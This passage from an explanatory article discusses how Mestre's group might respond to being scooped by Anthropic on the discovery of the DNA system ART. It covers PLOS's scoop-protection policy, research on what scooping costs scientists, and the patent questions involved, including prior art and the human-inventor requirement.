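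PLOS Biology gives the second team six months to submit its paper after the first team's paper is published or posted as a preprint. PLOS's *The importance of being second* lists five other journals with a similar rule, including PLOS Genetics and PLOS Computational Biology. All six waive their usual novelty requirement during that period. The policy is for work that was nearly complete when the rival published. PLOS's *Complementary Research* also covers papers already submitted when a rival's paper or preprint appears.

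Mestre's group would have until about 11 April 2027 if PLOS Biology counted from the bioRxiv posting, or until about 23 March if it counted from the report on Anthropic's site. The group would need to ask the editors which date applies and whether its work was far enough along in September to qualify.

A paper accepted under this policy would let other scientists compare the two findings, and the group could publish dated files with it. The paper would not make the group first, but it might pass peer review before Anthropic's does, which would put the group ahead on validation, the second of Vale and Hyman's two steps.

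The loss from being second may be smaller than scientists fear. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study by Hill and Stein of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. The biologists expected a scooped project to receive 59% fewer citations, but the actual drop was just over a third of that. Mestre may lose more, because few protein structures get as much publicity as ART did.

Hill and Stein also found that rewarding speed lowers quality. Scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their results two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but did significantly worse work. If Mestre's group held ART back to find out what it does, it was being careful in the way we want scientists to be, and giving credit strictly to whoever publishes first would penalize the group for that.

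### Patents

Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new by comparing it with prior art, mostly whatever was available to the public before the application. Confidential drafts usually don't count, so Mestre's files wouldn't normally block an Anthropic patent, even if they proved that he knew first. The main exception is an earlier patent application, which can count even if it was still secret when the rival applied. The United States used to favour the first to invent, which is why laboratory records mattered so much in the CRISPR patent fight between the University of California and the Broad Institute. For applications since March 2013, it has generally favoured the first inventor to file.

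A patent on ART would face other obstacles. American law doesn't allow patents on natural DNA merely because someone has isolated it, and nobody has yet shown a use for the system. The law also requires a human inventor, so Anthropic's statements that Claude worked autonomously could count against a patent. Neither Recul nor Sabah mentions an application by either side, but patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months. One filed just before the announcement would become public around March 2028.
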